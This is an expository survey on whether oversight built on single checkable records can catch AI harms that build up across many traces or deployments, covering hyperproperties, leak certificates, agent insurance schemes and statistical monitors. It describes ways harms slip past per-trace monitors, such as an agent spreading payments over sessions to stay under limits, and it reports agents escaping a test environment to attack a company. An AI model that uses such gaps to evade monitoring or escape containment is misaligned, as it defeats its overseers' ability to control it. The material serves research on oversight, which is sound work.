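# Whether oversight based on locally checkable evidence can detect harms that accumulate across AI deployments

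## What locally checkable evidence is, and which harms accumulate

Auditing an AI system means looking for evidence that it has broken a rule, which may be a law or its developer's own policy. The most convenient evidence is a single record, such as a transcript in which a bank's chatbot prints a customer's card number. Anyone who reads the transcript can confirm the breach, whatever the chatbot said in its other conversations. Many schemes for overseeing AI rest on the assumption that a violation will leave a record like this, but some harms leave none. A chatbot can reveal a person's salary through a series of answers that are each harmless, and a hiring tool can reject slightly more applicants from one group without any single rejection looking wrong. Whether oversight based on single records can detect such harms is disputed, and the arguments draw on computer security and privacy law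 as much as on AI research.

### Traces, deployments and certificates

A trace is the record of one run of a system, including its input, actions and output. For a chatbot, the trace is one conversation. For an agent, a system that acts through software tools, it also includes every file the agent opened and every message it sent. A deployment is one system in use by one organisation for one purpose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial operation. The same model may be used in thousands of deployments, answering a bank's customers in one and sorting a retailer's job applications in another.

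A certificate, or witness, is a short object that proves a violation to anyone who runs a quick check. Suppose the bank's rule is that its chatbot must never print a card number, and an auditor finds a prompt that makes it print one. Language models pick each word partly by chance, but software can record and replay those random choices. The auditor can therefore give a stranger the prompt, the output and the random choices from that run. The stranger reruns the model, gets the same output and compares it with the bank's list of card numbers. This takes minutes, and the stranger doesn't have to trust the auditor or see any other conversation. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) defines a witness in this way, as a prompt together with the random choices under which the model leaked. The stranger must run the model under the same conditions.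 In the paper's tests, an exact repeat reproduced every output, but running the prompts in batches changed the verdict in one of 48 cases.

Now suppose the bank wants to prove the opposite, that no prompt will ever get a card number out. A clean transcript can't prove this, because it covers only its own prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments it reads) can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, so an auditor who tries a million of them and finds nothing has left almost all of them untested. An argument from the model's structure can sometimes replace testing every prompt, but Feng and Stiller prove that, for models in general, there is no short, quickly checkable proof that a model is clean unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false.

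Locally checkable evidence, the broader term, is evidence of a violation that someone can verify from one record, or a few, without examining the rest of the system's use. It has two limits even where it works well. First, it needs an agreed test of what counts as a violation. Feng and Stiller use a program that accepts or rejects each output, so their model excludes leaks in a form that no efficient program can decode. Second, it proves that something happened but not how often. If the rule allows a leak in at most one run in a million, a single leaking transcript shows that the probability of a leak is above zero, but not whether it is above the limit.

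### Rules about one trace and rules about many

Computer scientists sorted rules by the evidence needed to show a breach long before chatbots were audited. The simplest kind of rule is a trace property, which divides traces into allowed and forbidden ones. Let P be the set of allowed traces and T the set of all traces a system can produce. The system obeys the rule if every trace in T is also in P (T ⊆ P), so an inspector can judge each trace without looking at the others.

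Some trace properties are safety properties, in a technical sense much narrower than "AI safety". A safety property forbids a bad event that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Once a network write follows a file read, the log up to that moment is a complete proof of the violation, and the inspector doesn't need the rest. Certificates are easy to produce for such rules because the relevant part of the log is the certificate. The same is true of the printed card number.

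Many rules that people care about relate several traces to each other. Clarkson and Schneider named these rules hyperproperties in 2008. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the systems the rule permits, and a system whose set of traces is T obeys it if T ∈ H. The extra layer of sets allows rules under which one trace is acceptable only if some other trace exists, or only if the rest of the traces meet some condition.

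*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a conference management system in which every submission should be immediately visible to every member of the programme committee. If an author's log shows a paper submitted at two o'clock and a committee member's log shows an empty list a minute later, the two logs together prove a fault, although each looks normal by itself.

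Security researchers had worked with such rules for decades under other names, as Finkbeiner (2025) recounts in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*. The classic one is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982. It requires that what users with low clearance see does not depend on what users with high clearance do. Suppose a junior user gets the message "server busy". To decide whether the message reveals something about a senior user's activity, an inspector has to know what the junior user would have seen if the senior user had done nothing, and that information is in a different trace.

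*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) applies the idea to AI services that many customers share. Suppose an assistant tells customer A, "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Road." The sentence reads the same whether the address is A's or leaked from customer B's account. One test is to change B's data, run the request again, and see whether the address changes. If the system is deterministic, two runs can settle the question. But language models' answers vary between runs even without a leak. Xu proves that when both versions of B's data can produce all the same answers with different probabilities, no finite number of reruns can establish a leak with certainty, so the reruns provide only statistical evidence.

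Proving that a rule was broken can also take more than two traces. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k traces are always enough to prove a violation. Their example is a secret that a system stores in k pieces, all needed to rebuild it. The system is allowed to output some of the pieces over its lifetime but never all of them, so proving a violation can take as many as k traces. If the rule covers secrets with any number of pieces, no single k is large enough for all cases, though some finite set of traces can still prove each breach.

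Consider the rule that a system's mean response time, over everything it ever does, must be at most one second. Clarkson and Schneider conclude that no finite set of observations can refute this rule, because further fast responses can always bring the mean back down. For example, an inspector may have a log of 1,000 requests that took five seconds each, but if the system also handles 100,000 other requests in a hundredth of a second each, its mean is about 0.06 seconds. Clarkson and Schneider also mention the alternative of capping the response time in every run. The cap is a safety property, so one slow run violates it, but it is a stricter rule than the limit on the mean.

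A company's log for last year is finite, however, so anyone who holds all of it can compute last year's average exactly. But the evidence is then the whole log, which is too long to pass easily to a stranger. Auditors also usually want to know how the system tends to behave, including in cases that haven't come up yet, and they can only estimate that.

Observation alone can neither prove nor disprove compliance with some rules. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, start with a rule that all runs must agree on when a certain event occurs. Two runs that disagree prove a violation, but no amount of agreement proves compliance, since the next run might differ. They then consider a rule that every run must agree with at least one other run. Under this rule, a run with no match doesn't prove a violation either, because a later run may match it. The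 same difficulty affects data minimisation, the principle in European law that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. A lender could justify asking for a date of birth by producing two applications that differ only in that date and get different decisions. If its log contains no such pair, the date may be unnecessary, or the lender may not have received such a pair yet. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, conclude more generally that monitoring such rules requires knowledge of the system beyond the observed runs.

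### Four levels of evidence

For AI oversight, it helps to sort evidence by how much of a system's use someone has to look at before a violation shows.

At the lowest level one trace is enough. The chatbot prints a card number, and a checker compares sixteen digits with a list.

At the next level, a reviewer needs a few linked traces to see the harm. Suppose a company's internal assistant may give out payroll totals but never an individual's pay. On Monday somebody asks for the total payroll of a team of ten and gets 500,000. On Tuesday somebody asks for the total without Ann and gets 445,000. Both answers comply with the rule, but together they reveal that Ann earns 55,000, which the rule was meant to keep private. This evidence is still locally checkable, because a person with both traces only has to subtract one total from the other. But the pair is hard to find, because a log of a million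 traces contains about 500 billion pairs and the two questions may have come from different accounts.

The link between traces can also be missing from the record. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two agents in one firm. One is permitted to read a deal room full of confidential information, and the other is permitted to send messages to the trading desk. A breach occurs only if something the first agent read ended up in what the second one sent, and a log that lists just the actions doesn't show whether that happened. If the software attaches a tag that stays with the confidential data wherever it goes, a single trace containing the tag may be enough. So the level of evidence needed depends on what an organisation records as well as on what went wrong.

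At the third level the evidence is a statistic over many traces in one deployment. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, meaning that among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had wrongly flagged a larger share of them. No single file could show this, because a file in which someone rated high-risk did not reoffend shows only one mistaken forecast, and every forecasting tool makes some. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score went with the same chance of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that an auditing tool supported both claims, since each side was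 using a different definition of fairness. People rarely dispute whether something is a card number, but somebody has to choose the definition behind a statistic, and the choice can decide the result. For a related reason, Janssen's test for whether a record can support a legal finding leaves out fairness and non-discrimination, because the test covers findings about particular events and these are properties of a whole distribution of behaviour.

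The fourth level is a statistic over many deployments. Suppose 1,000 employers screen applicants with the same model. Each receives 50 applications a year from people over 55, and the model wrongly rejects one of the 50 because of age. An employer who examined its own figures would see a difference of one rejection, which could easily be chance. Across all the employers, the model wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, and nobody holds the records that would show it. Rao and colleagues include large-scale impacts among their six categories of monitoring, but to keep the task manageable they limit themselves to the AI system and the components it directly interacts with. They leave out societal indicators and broader economic trends, which would have to supply much of the evidence at this level.

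### Two kinds of accumulating harm

An accumulating harm is negligible or invisible in each trace but serious when summed over many traces or deployments. Privacy lawyers described this pattern before language models were widely used. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) points out that an unwanted email or a broken promise about data sharing looks trivial in isolation, but that hundreds or thousands of companies do these things to millions of people. It argues that American courts tend to miss the total harm because they look for an individual with a tangible and immediate injury. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) likewise contrasts the acute and obvious harms of traditional injury law with targeted advertising, which consists of many small violations over time.

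One kind of accumulating harm is the diffuse privacy leak, in which multiple outputs together disclose something that no single output does. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built test cases in which different AI agents each hold one table of data that is harmless on its own. In their leading example, an attacker learns from one agent that a customer number belongs to John, and from another that this customer bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit. A third agent's insurance records contain no heart diagnosis. The attacker can infer that John is privately worried about his heart, which none of the agents disclosed. When the agents had no defence beyond reasoning step by step before they replied, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. That figure is close to a worst case, because the attacker started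 with a correct plan of what to ask.

John's case is easy for an auditor because three answers side by side make the inference plain. Detection is harder when each answer reveals only a little. Suppose the payroll assistant adds a new random error of about 10,000 to each total. Monday's and Tuesday's answers then don't reveal much about Ann's pay, and no single pair of answers would prove a leak. But someone who asks both questions a few hundred times and averages the results will get close to 55,000.

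The other kind is the slow distributional harm, a gradual or small change in how outcomes, errors or influence are distributed across groups or a population. Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot that answers 400,000 questions a year, half of them from people writing in their second language. At first it gets 4% of answers wrong for both groups, but after a series of updates the rate for second-language writers rises to 7% while the rate for native speakers stays the same. Second-language writers then receive 6,000 more wrong answers a year, and they may find it harder to notice or contest a mistake. Each of these wrong answers looks like the errors the chatbot was already making.

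Harms like this differ from harms that are merely rare. If a chatbot prints a card number once in ten million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts has a one in a thousand chance of containing it. An auditor who comes across the card number will recognize the harm at once, and reading more transcripts improves her chance of finding it. A sample of 10,000 questions to the benefits office would contain about 200 wrong answers to native speakers and about 350 to everyone else. The harm is already in the sample, but unless the auditor sorts the answers by who was asking, she sees only 550 ordinary mistakes. Reading another 10,000 answers would show her about 550 more.

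## The view that checkable violations are enough to oversee AI systems

Some designers of oversight schemes would rely almost entirely on certificates, which are single records that prove a rule was broken. Regulators or companies write rules whose violations can be proved this way, companies pledge money to back those rules, and anyone who presents a certificate is paid. Nobody has to examine all of a system's use, because a company that expects somebody to find its violations has a reason to prevent them.

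### What a certificate offers

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working scheme of this kind for AI agents. For example, a company might promise that its email agent will write only to addresses on a list. The promise is written as a small program that reads the trace of one session and returns "satisfied" or "violated", always giving the same answer for the same trace. The company locks up money under a contract on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can change. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim with a deposit. If the trace shows a violation, the contract pays the user from the locked money. If it doesn't, the company keeps the deposit.

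The user doesn't have to trust the company to preserve its log. After each recorded action, the software sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log so far, and any later change to those entries produces a different fingerprint. A company that can't supply a matching log within three days loses the claim. The company doesn't have to trust the user either, because a false accusation fails the check and the accuser loses the deposit. Hua and colleagues point out that without such a scheme, users with a complaint depend on human review and often on logs held by the company they are complaining about. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms also capped each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

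Certificates also let many people search at once. An official inspectorate has a fixed staff, but a reward for proven breaches can draw in every user. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for verifying the output of neural networks, lets anyone challenge a result. Both sides put down a deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs. The scheme supplements these volunteers with random audits, which users pay for through their fees. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a related design for supply chains, gives a reason to doubt that volunteers will be enough. Monitoring is expensive, and only the first person to report a given contradiction gets paid. Each searcher therefore risks working for nothing, so together they search less than would be worthwhile.

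Hua and colleagues' scheme caught a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, across three benchmarks of agents' behaviour. Many of the misses came from permissions that existed only in conversation. If a user writes "fine, go ahead", a simple program can't tell which action the user approved. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record such permissions in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8%, with a false positive rate of about 7%. The scheme also depends on trusting that the company installed the recording software properly, that the agent can't get around it, and that an independent verifier follows the protocol. It covers only objective rules, such as "never send money to account 183509", and excludes rules that need interpretation, such as "never send money to people I don't like".

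### Checking a leak, finding one and ruling one out

The usefulness of certificates also depends on how hard they are to find. Feng and Stiller studied this difficulty for leaks of protected text. In their model, an attacker sends a language model one prompt, and a program called the judge reads the reply and decides whether it is a leak.

Checking a leak that somebody has already found takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat such problems as manageable, unlike problems where each extra word in the prompt multiplies the work.

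Deciding whether any prompt makes a model leak is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here, the proof is the leaking prompt together with the model's random choices. "Complete" means that the question is as hard as any other in NP. To show this, Feng and Stiller start from a well-known hard problem, which is deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. They construct a model that reads its prompt as a list of settings and prints the secret only if those settings make the formula true. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible prompts. A fast method for detecting leaks in every model would also solve every such formula quickly, and nobody knows a method that can.

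Certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a prompt that leaks. A company with a clean model generally has no short proof that the model is clean, unless NP and co-NP are equal.

Rules that allow some leaks are even harder to check. Suppose the bank accepts a leak probability of up to 1% for any prompt. If the model uses 50 random bits in a reply, each prompt has 2⁵⁰ possible runs, and checking a prompt exactly requires knowing how many of them leak. Deciding whether more than a given fraction of runs leak is complete for PP, the class of questions about whether most of a huge set of possibilities have some property. Certifying that every prompt stays within the limit is complete for co-NP^PP, which is roughly what co-NP would become if the checker could get instant answers to PP questions.

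The accuser also loses the certificate, which matters for this view. Even if the accuser hands over the worst possible prompt, a stranger can't quickly confirm that its exact leak probability is above 1%. Feng and Stiller show that confirmation is easier when violations are well above the limit. If a prompt leaks 5% of the time, a stranger who runs it 1,000 times will see about 50 leaks, compared with about ten for a model at the 1% limit. That result is convincing, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the check, but it is already a statistical test.

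These are worst-case results, and some models are easier to certify than others. Feng and Stiller show that certification takes polynomial time for a simplified language model in which almost every step uses only nearby words. When they allow two layers that each combine information from the whole prompt, certification can become co-NP-complete again. A company can also avoid the problem by adding a trusted filter that substitutes a harmless reply whenever the judge flags one. This works well for card numbers, because the program that recognises a violation can also prevent it. But the judge checks one reply at a time, so the filter would let through both of the payroll answers that together reveal Ann's salary.

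### How often a search misses

Feng and Stiller also measured how often a limited search overlooks a leak. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise invented 16-character secrets, known as canaries, and then to refuse requests for them. For each secret they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims and the form of the output. They then ran every prompt, so they knew which ones made the model leak the secret.

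The secret leaked on at least one prompt in 30 of 48 combinations of a secret and a model version. An auditor who tested 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak in an expected 41% of those 30 cases. Most of the misses came from 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts leaked the secret. With exactly seven leaking prompts, the auditor has about a 64% chance of missing them all. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor must test 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

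One method favoured prompts similar to those that had already produced leaks. It found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice, but still missed every leak in about 43% of cases. It had no leaks to guide its choices until it found the first, so it mainly found more leaks in cases where it had already found one.

More searchers would help. Sixteen people who divided the 4,096 prompts among themselves could check all of them with 256 tries each. If they chose at random without coordinating, they would still miss a single leaking prompt about 36% of the time. Real prompts are far too numerous for any group to check them all. The exact miss rate depends on these two models and this set of prompts, so it is weak evidence about commercial chatbots. Still, many searches failed even though the target was a known string of 16 characters, which is about as easy to recognise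 as a leak can be.

Feng and Stiller calculate from the 256 clean results that, at 95% confidence, up to 46 of the 4,096 prompts could still leak. This bounds how common leaks are but doesn't show whether any exist.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove a more general version of the point. They consider any automated search that proposes attacks, tests each one and eventually stops. Every such search, however good, will stop without finding the flaw in infinitely many unsafe programs. A better search finds more flaws within the same budget, but a failed search still doesn't show whether the program has no flaw or the search hasn't reached it yet. Their example is the breach of July 2026, in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated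 the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Kang and Kim don't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. An engineer may be able to show that a program starts in a safe state and that no single step can take it from a safe state to an unsafe one. This proof covers every possible run without testing each one. Engineers have produced such proofs for some conventional software, but each program needs its own proof, and no method works for all programs.

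### An audit over a limited number of steps

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a more hopeful result about confirming safety. A corrigible agent lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi first proves that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs another program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. Predicting the agent's behaviour therefore requires predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, which Turing proved impossible in general in 1936.

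The result changes when the auditor looks only at the first H steps of a run, where the auditor chooses H and it doesn't grow too fast with the size of the system. Nayebi's Proposition 5 states that safety over those steps can be decided in randomised polynomial time, meaning by a fast method that uses chance and has only a small probability of error. It also states that the audit can protect privacy, because each answer the auditor receives carries random noise and the whole procedure is a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the fact being proved.

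In the proof, the auditor runs the agent many times, for H steps each time. Each run gives a 1 if a violation occurred and a 0 if it didn't, plus some noise to hide the individual result. The auditor averages these noisy values and declares the agent safe if the average is below one quarter.

That procedure does not fully establish the proposition, which defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten will average about 0.1, and the auditor will declare it safe. A lower cut-off and more runs would catch that agent but could still miss a rarer violation. Feng and Stiller's construction suggests that no fast method can always distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. An agent could assign random truth values to the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula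 true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast test for zero would solve a co-NP-complete problem, which few complexity theorists think possible even for a randomized algorithm. The proof does support an efficient way to distinguish agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave often.

The zero-knowledge part is also modest. In the proof, the auditor runs the test alone, so the company sends no messages and reveals nothing extra. But this assumes that the auditor can already run the agent, and most outsiders can't run a company's private model.

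For accumulating harms, the bigger limitation is what the audit counts. A longer horizon would catch an agent that behaves well for H steps and misbehaves at the next one, but no horizon would catch a harm spread over separate runs. If the forbidden event is the payroll assistant stating an individual's salary, each session in which it gives a slightly inaccurate team total scores 0. The average over any number of these sessions is also 0, even if a user has worked out Ann's salary from them. Counting wrong answers at the benefits office would also miss the harm there. The overall error rate rises from 4% to 5.5%, far below one quarter, and the average doesn't show that the whole increase fell on people writing in their second language.

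Nayebi models one gradual harm, the slow loss of human control. A meter tracks this loss, and each action moves it by an amount the designer assigned to that action, plus a little noise. But the meter starts from zero in every run, so it can't register an effect that builds up over a thousand short runs.

### Breaches that finite records cannot confirm

In the cases discussed so far, a violation has been easy to prove once found. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that this is true for some rules but not others. The paper compares three rules using a hypothetical gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run and accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

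| Rule | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can finite evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

The first row covers safety properties, and certificates rely on the asymmetry in that row. The second row is less obvious, because some breaches of confidentiality are easy to prove. For example, two runs are enough to prove a breach if a program publishes 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when the secret is 1.

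Suppose the program publishes 0 immediately when the secret is 0. When the secret is 1, it first searches for a solution to a puzzle and publishes 0 only if it finds one. If the puzzle has no solution, the output stays blank forever when the secret is 1, and this difference reveals the secret. An observer who sees a blank output can't tell whether the program is leaking or just slow, however long they wait. The gatekeeper can read the code, but to tell whether the program leaks, they have to know whether the puzzle has a solution, and no method can decide that for every puzzle.

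For a chatbot that replies within seconds, this obstacle matters little. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also indicate that the hard cases are untypical. But the wider lesson about confidentiality still applies to chatbots, because a rule that outputs must not depend on a secret is a hyperproperty, so one transcript can't show a breach. The bank's rule about card numbers avoids this problem by forbidding certain strings. It therefore belongs in the first row of the table, but it covers only the part of confidentiality that can be expressed as a ban on strings.

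Some designers of accountability schemes openly accept this boundary. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that the people affected by an AI agent should vote with contributions on whether it may keep running. The company posts a bond and loses it if the agent does verified harm. Hardware can attest facts, such as which model ran and how much computing power it used, but judging whether the result was harmful needs an audit or something like a court. Chandra and colleagues write that the mechanism suits cases with a credible way to establish the outcome, such as whether the power grid stayed up, and is unsuitable "where harm is diffuse, delayed, or contested". Small privacy leaks are diffuse, and a shift in error rates between groups is usually diffuse, delayed and contested.

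### Changing the rule so that a certificate exists

Defenders of certificates can reply that regulators can choose rules that are easy to check. In traffic law, for example, people can dispute whether someone drove dangerously, but a single camera reading can prove that a driver broke the speed limit. Regulators can do the same for AI in several ways.

One way to make a rule checkable is to add a deadline. A log can prove that a system failed to answer within a minute, even though nobody can prove that it will never answer. Pérez-Acle shows that when any of the three rules covers only the first T steps, both compliance and violations can be checked. However, for some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running them for the full T steps.

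Another is a cap on totals. Hua and colleagues implemented rules that limit the number of actions and the cumulative amounts within a session. Suppose an agent makes payments of 100 each, none of them suspicious. If the session limit is 5,000, the 51st payment breaks it, and the trace up to that payment is a certificate of the violation, so a harm that built up across many small actions is visible in one record.

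A regulator can also treat missing evidence as a violation, as Hua and colleagues do when they rule against a company that can't produce its log. The company then has a reason to keep required records, and an accuser only has to show that one is missing.

These changes are useful, and for many harms they may be the best available option. But the new rule forbids something different from the old one. For the payroll assistant that adds a random error of about 10,000 to each total, a regulator might let each account ask for the same total at most 20 times, so that a log with 21 requests proves a breach. An employee who asks 20 times for the team's total and 20 times for the total without Ann can estimate her salary to within about 3,200. If ten colleagues do the same and share their results, the error falls to about 1,000. They then know Ann's salary of 55,000 fairly closely, although every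 account has obeyed the rule. A payroll manager who checks the total every working day breaks the rule without learning anything improper.

A lower cap would reduce the leak but also block more legitimate work. A cap on all accounts together would stop the colleagues, but only if someone keeps a combined count. The session limit on payments has the same weakness. An agent that spreads its payments over twenty sessions can stay below 5,000 in each, and a program that reads only one session's trace at a time will return "satisfied" every time.

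Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying AI systems over an unlimited range of inputs can pass only good systems, pass every good system and run in polynomial time, although any two of these are possible together. In the paper's simplest example, a system is acceptable if it gives a certain output for at least 95% of inputs. One system does so for 96% and another for 94%, and they differ only on a narrow band of inputs. If none of the test inputs falls in that band, the two systems get identical results. Random sampling from real use would eventually tell them apart, but only with a stated level of confidence. Defining a good system as one that passes a fixed test would avoid the problem, but Agarwal notes that this defeats the purpose of a guarantee, because a system could then pass and still behave in any way at all on other inputs.

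Even a complete mathematical proof of safety depends on the rule being the right one. Kang and Kim list the adequacy of the definitions among the conditions that such a proof relies on but can't establish. A company could prove that no account ever asked for a total 21 times, but that proof would not cover Ann's case.

Slow distributional harms are harder to redefine as checkable violations, because it isn't clear which single event to forbid. The benefits office could require its chatbot to refer every appeal question to a human, and one transcript would then be enough to prove a violation. But the chatbot could follow this rule and still give second-language writers wrong answers to 7% of their other questions. The office could instead require a published comparison of error rates every three months. A missing report would be easy to prove, but it wouldn't show that the error rates differed,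 and producing the report would require grading thousands of answers.

Someone also has to decide where to set the new limit. A regulator who allows 20 requests for a payroll total needs to know how much 20 noisy answers reveal and how many accounts are likely to combine their answers. The benefits office would have no reason to write a special rule for second-language writers until someone had compared their error rate with everyone else's.

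## The view that accumulating harms can only be shown statistically

On a second view, only comparing rates in this way can show an accumulating harm. A certificate has to be something that a system obeying the rule would never produce. Suppose a lender's model should refuse women no more often than equally qualified men, but it refuses 10.5% of the women and 10% of the men. A refusal letter to a woman doesn't prove that the model is unfair, because a fair model also refuses some women. Nor does a file of a thousand refusals, because a fair model will produce one too if it handles enough applications. The unfair model refuses women slightly more often, and only counting can show that. The same is true of misuse spread thinly over many records.

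### How much a single trace can reveal

Xu turns this argument into a limit on every monitor that reads one trace at a time. The monitor receives a trace from either a compliant or a violating system and must approve or block it. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compliant traces it approves and the share of violating traces it blocks. A monitor that approves everything scores 50%, and so does one that flips a coin.

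The limit depends on the total variation distance between the two systems, which ranges from 0 to 1. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between the two systems' probabilities of producing a trace in the set. If a fair model refuses 10% of women and an unfair one refuses 10.5%, and the monitor sees only the decision, the distance is 0.005.

Let A be the set of traces that the monitor approves. A compliant system produces a trace in A with probability P₀(A), and a violating system does so with probability P₁(A). The monitor blocks a violating trace with probability 1 − P₁(A), so

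balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The last bracket is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference over all sets of traces. Balanced accuracy is therefore at most one half plus half the distance. A distance of 0.01 limits it to 50.5%, and the lender's distance of 0.005 limits it to 50.25%. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly the traces that are more likely to come from the compliant system.

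The inequality is classical, as Xu acknowledges, and its proof assumes nothing about how the monitor decides, so a more intelligent monitor can't beat it. But the distance depends on what the trace contains. If the unfair model sometimes wrote "applicant is a woman" among its reasons for refusing, and the trace included those reasons, the distance would be larger and a monitor could do better.

### Why more traces give evidence but not proof

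An auditor can also read more traces. Suppose she knows that a fair model refuses exactly 10% of women, and she has to tell from a batch of decisions whether a model is fair or refuses 10.5%. With 500 decisions, the best possible balanced accuracy is about 57%. It rises to about 80% with 10,000 decisions and 97% with 50,000.

Confidence that a model is unfair never reaches 100%, because a fair model could have produced the same batches. Xu's theorem, which rules out proving unfairness with certainty from reruns, also gives the amount of data a statistical test requires. If the total variation distance between two systems is ε, telling them apart with a fixed level of reliability takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

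The square comes from the way chance variation shrinks as the number of flips grows. The share of heads from a fair coin typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points in 100 flips and about half a point in 10,000. Making the variation ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many flips. *ℓₚ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) explains that a slightly biased coin is hard to detect because it produces many heads and many tails, just as a fair coin does.

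Detecting rare harms that someone can recognise on sight takes far fewer samples than detecting a slight statistical bias. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, prove that random sampling needs at least on the order of 1/r samples to detect violations that occur at rate r. If a chatbot prints a card number in 1% of conversations, 300 random transcripts give a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor needs about 19,600 flips to have even an 80% chance of detecting that a coin lands heads 51% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a fair coin. Halving the leak rate doubles the number of transcripts needed to 600, while halving the coin's bias quadruples the number of flips needed to about 78,500.

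These figures assume that the auditor knows how a fair coin behaves. She usually doesn't know how a compliant AI system would behave, so she has to sample both a compliant system and the one she is auditing, and compare them. Xu cites a known result that the number of samples needed then grows as the larger of m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and m^(1/2)/ε², where m is the number of different outputs she distinguishes. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is about 140 samples for a yes-or-no answer and about 215,000 for a million possible replies. An auditor can realistically test whether women get more refusals, but not whether anything about the replies depends on the applicant's sex.

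### What no monitor could see, and what these monitors missed

Xu also tested how close language models come to the limit. The test cases covered 40 kinds of personal information, such as delivery addresses, in a service shared by many customers. For each kind, Xu listed four interchangeable values. A program drew two at random and flipped a coin to assign one to customer A and the other to somebody else. In a clean trace the assistant told A their own value, and in a leak it told A the other person's. The coin flip gave clean traces and leaks the same distribution, so the total variation distance between them was exactly zero.

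In other versions, some or all of the leaks showed a value of the wrong kind, such as "your delivery address is O+". The distance then equalled the share of leaks with this flaw. Xu also ran a control in which the leaked value was of the right kind but followed a pattern available only to the program that generated the test. The averages below are for nine models acting as monitors.

| What a leak looked like | Best possible balanced accuracy | Models' average | Why the models fell short of 100% |
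| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A value of the right kind, drawn at random | 50% | about 50% | The trace contained no evidence |
| A value of the right kind, following a hidden pattern | 100% | 49.8% | The models didn't know the pattern |
| A value of the wrong kind | 100% | 60.9% | The models didn't use evidence in front of them |

Only the first row shows a limit on monitoring itself. In the last row, a 20-line program that checked each value against a list scored 100%, while the best of the nine models scored 70%. Xu fixed much of this failure by adding an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind, which raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction made no difference when the distance was zero, as the theorem requires.

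The tested models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are old by late 2026, so the 60.9% figure is a poor guide to what current models would miss, but the 50% in the first row applies to any model.

The first version of the test had a flaw that was itself visible only in the aggregate. Two language models had reviewed all 40 cases and found nothing in any of them that would reveal a leak. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, the other customer's value was the larger or later one. The probability of a split this uneven occurring by chance is about 1 in 37,000. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's own findings.

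### Running the system again

When one trace contains no evidence, a monitor can get some by rerunning the request with the other customer's data changed. Xu compared this with asking the monitor to imagine the second run. Monitors told to imagine it scored 50.4%, no better than with the single trace. The value they gave for that run matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four values. They mostly repeated the value from the first trace.

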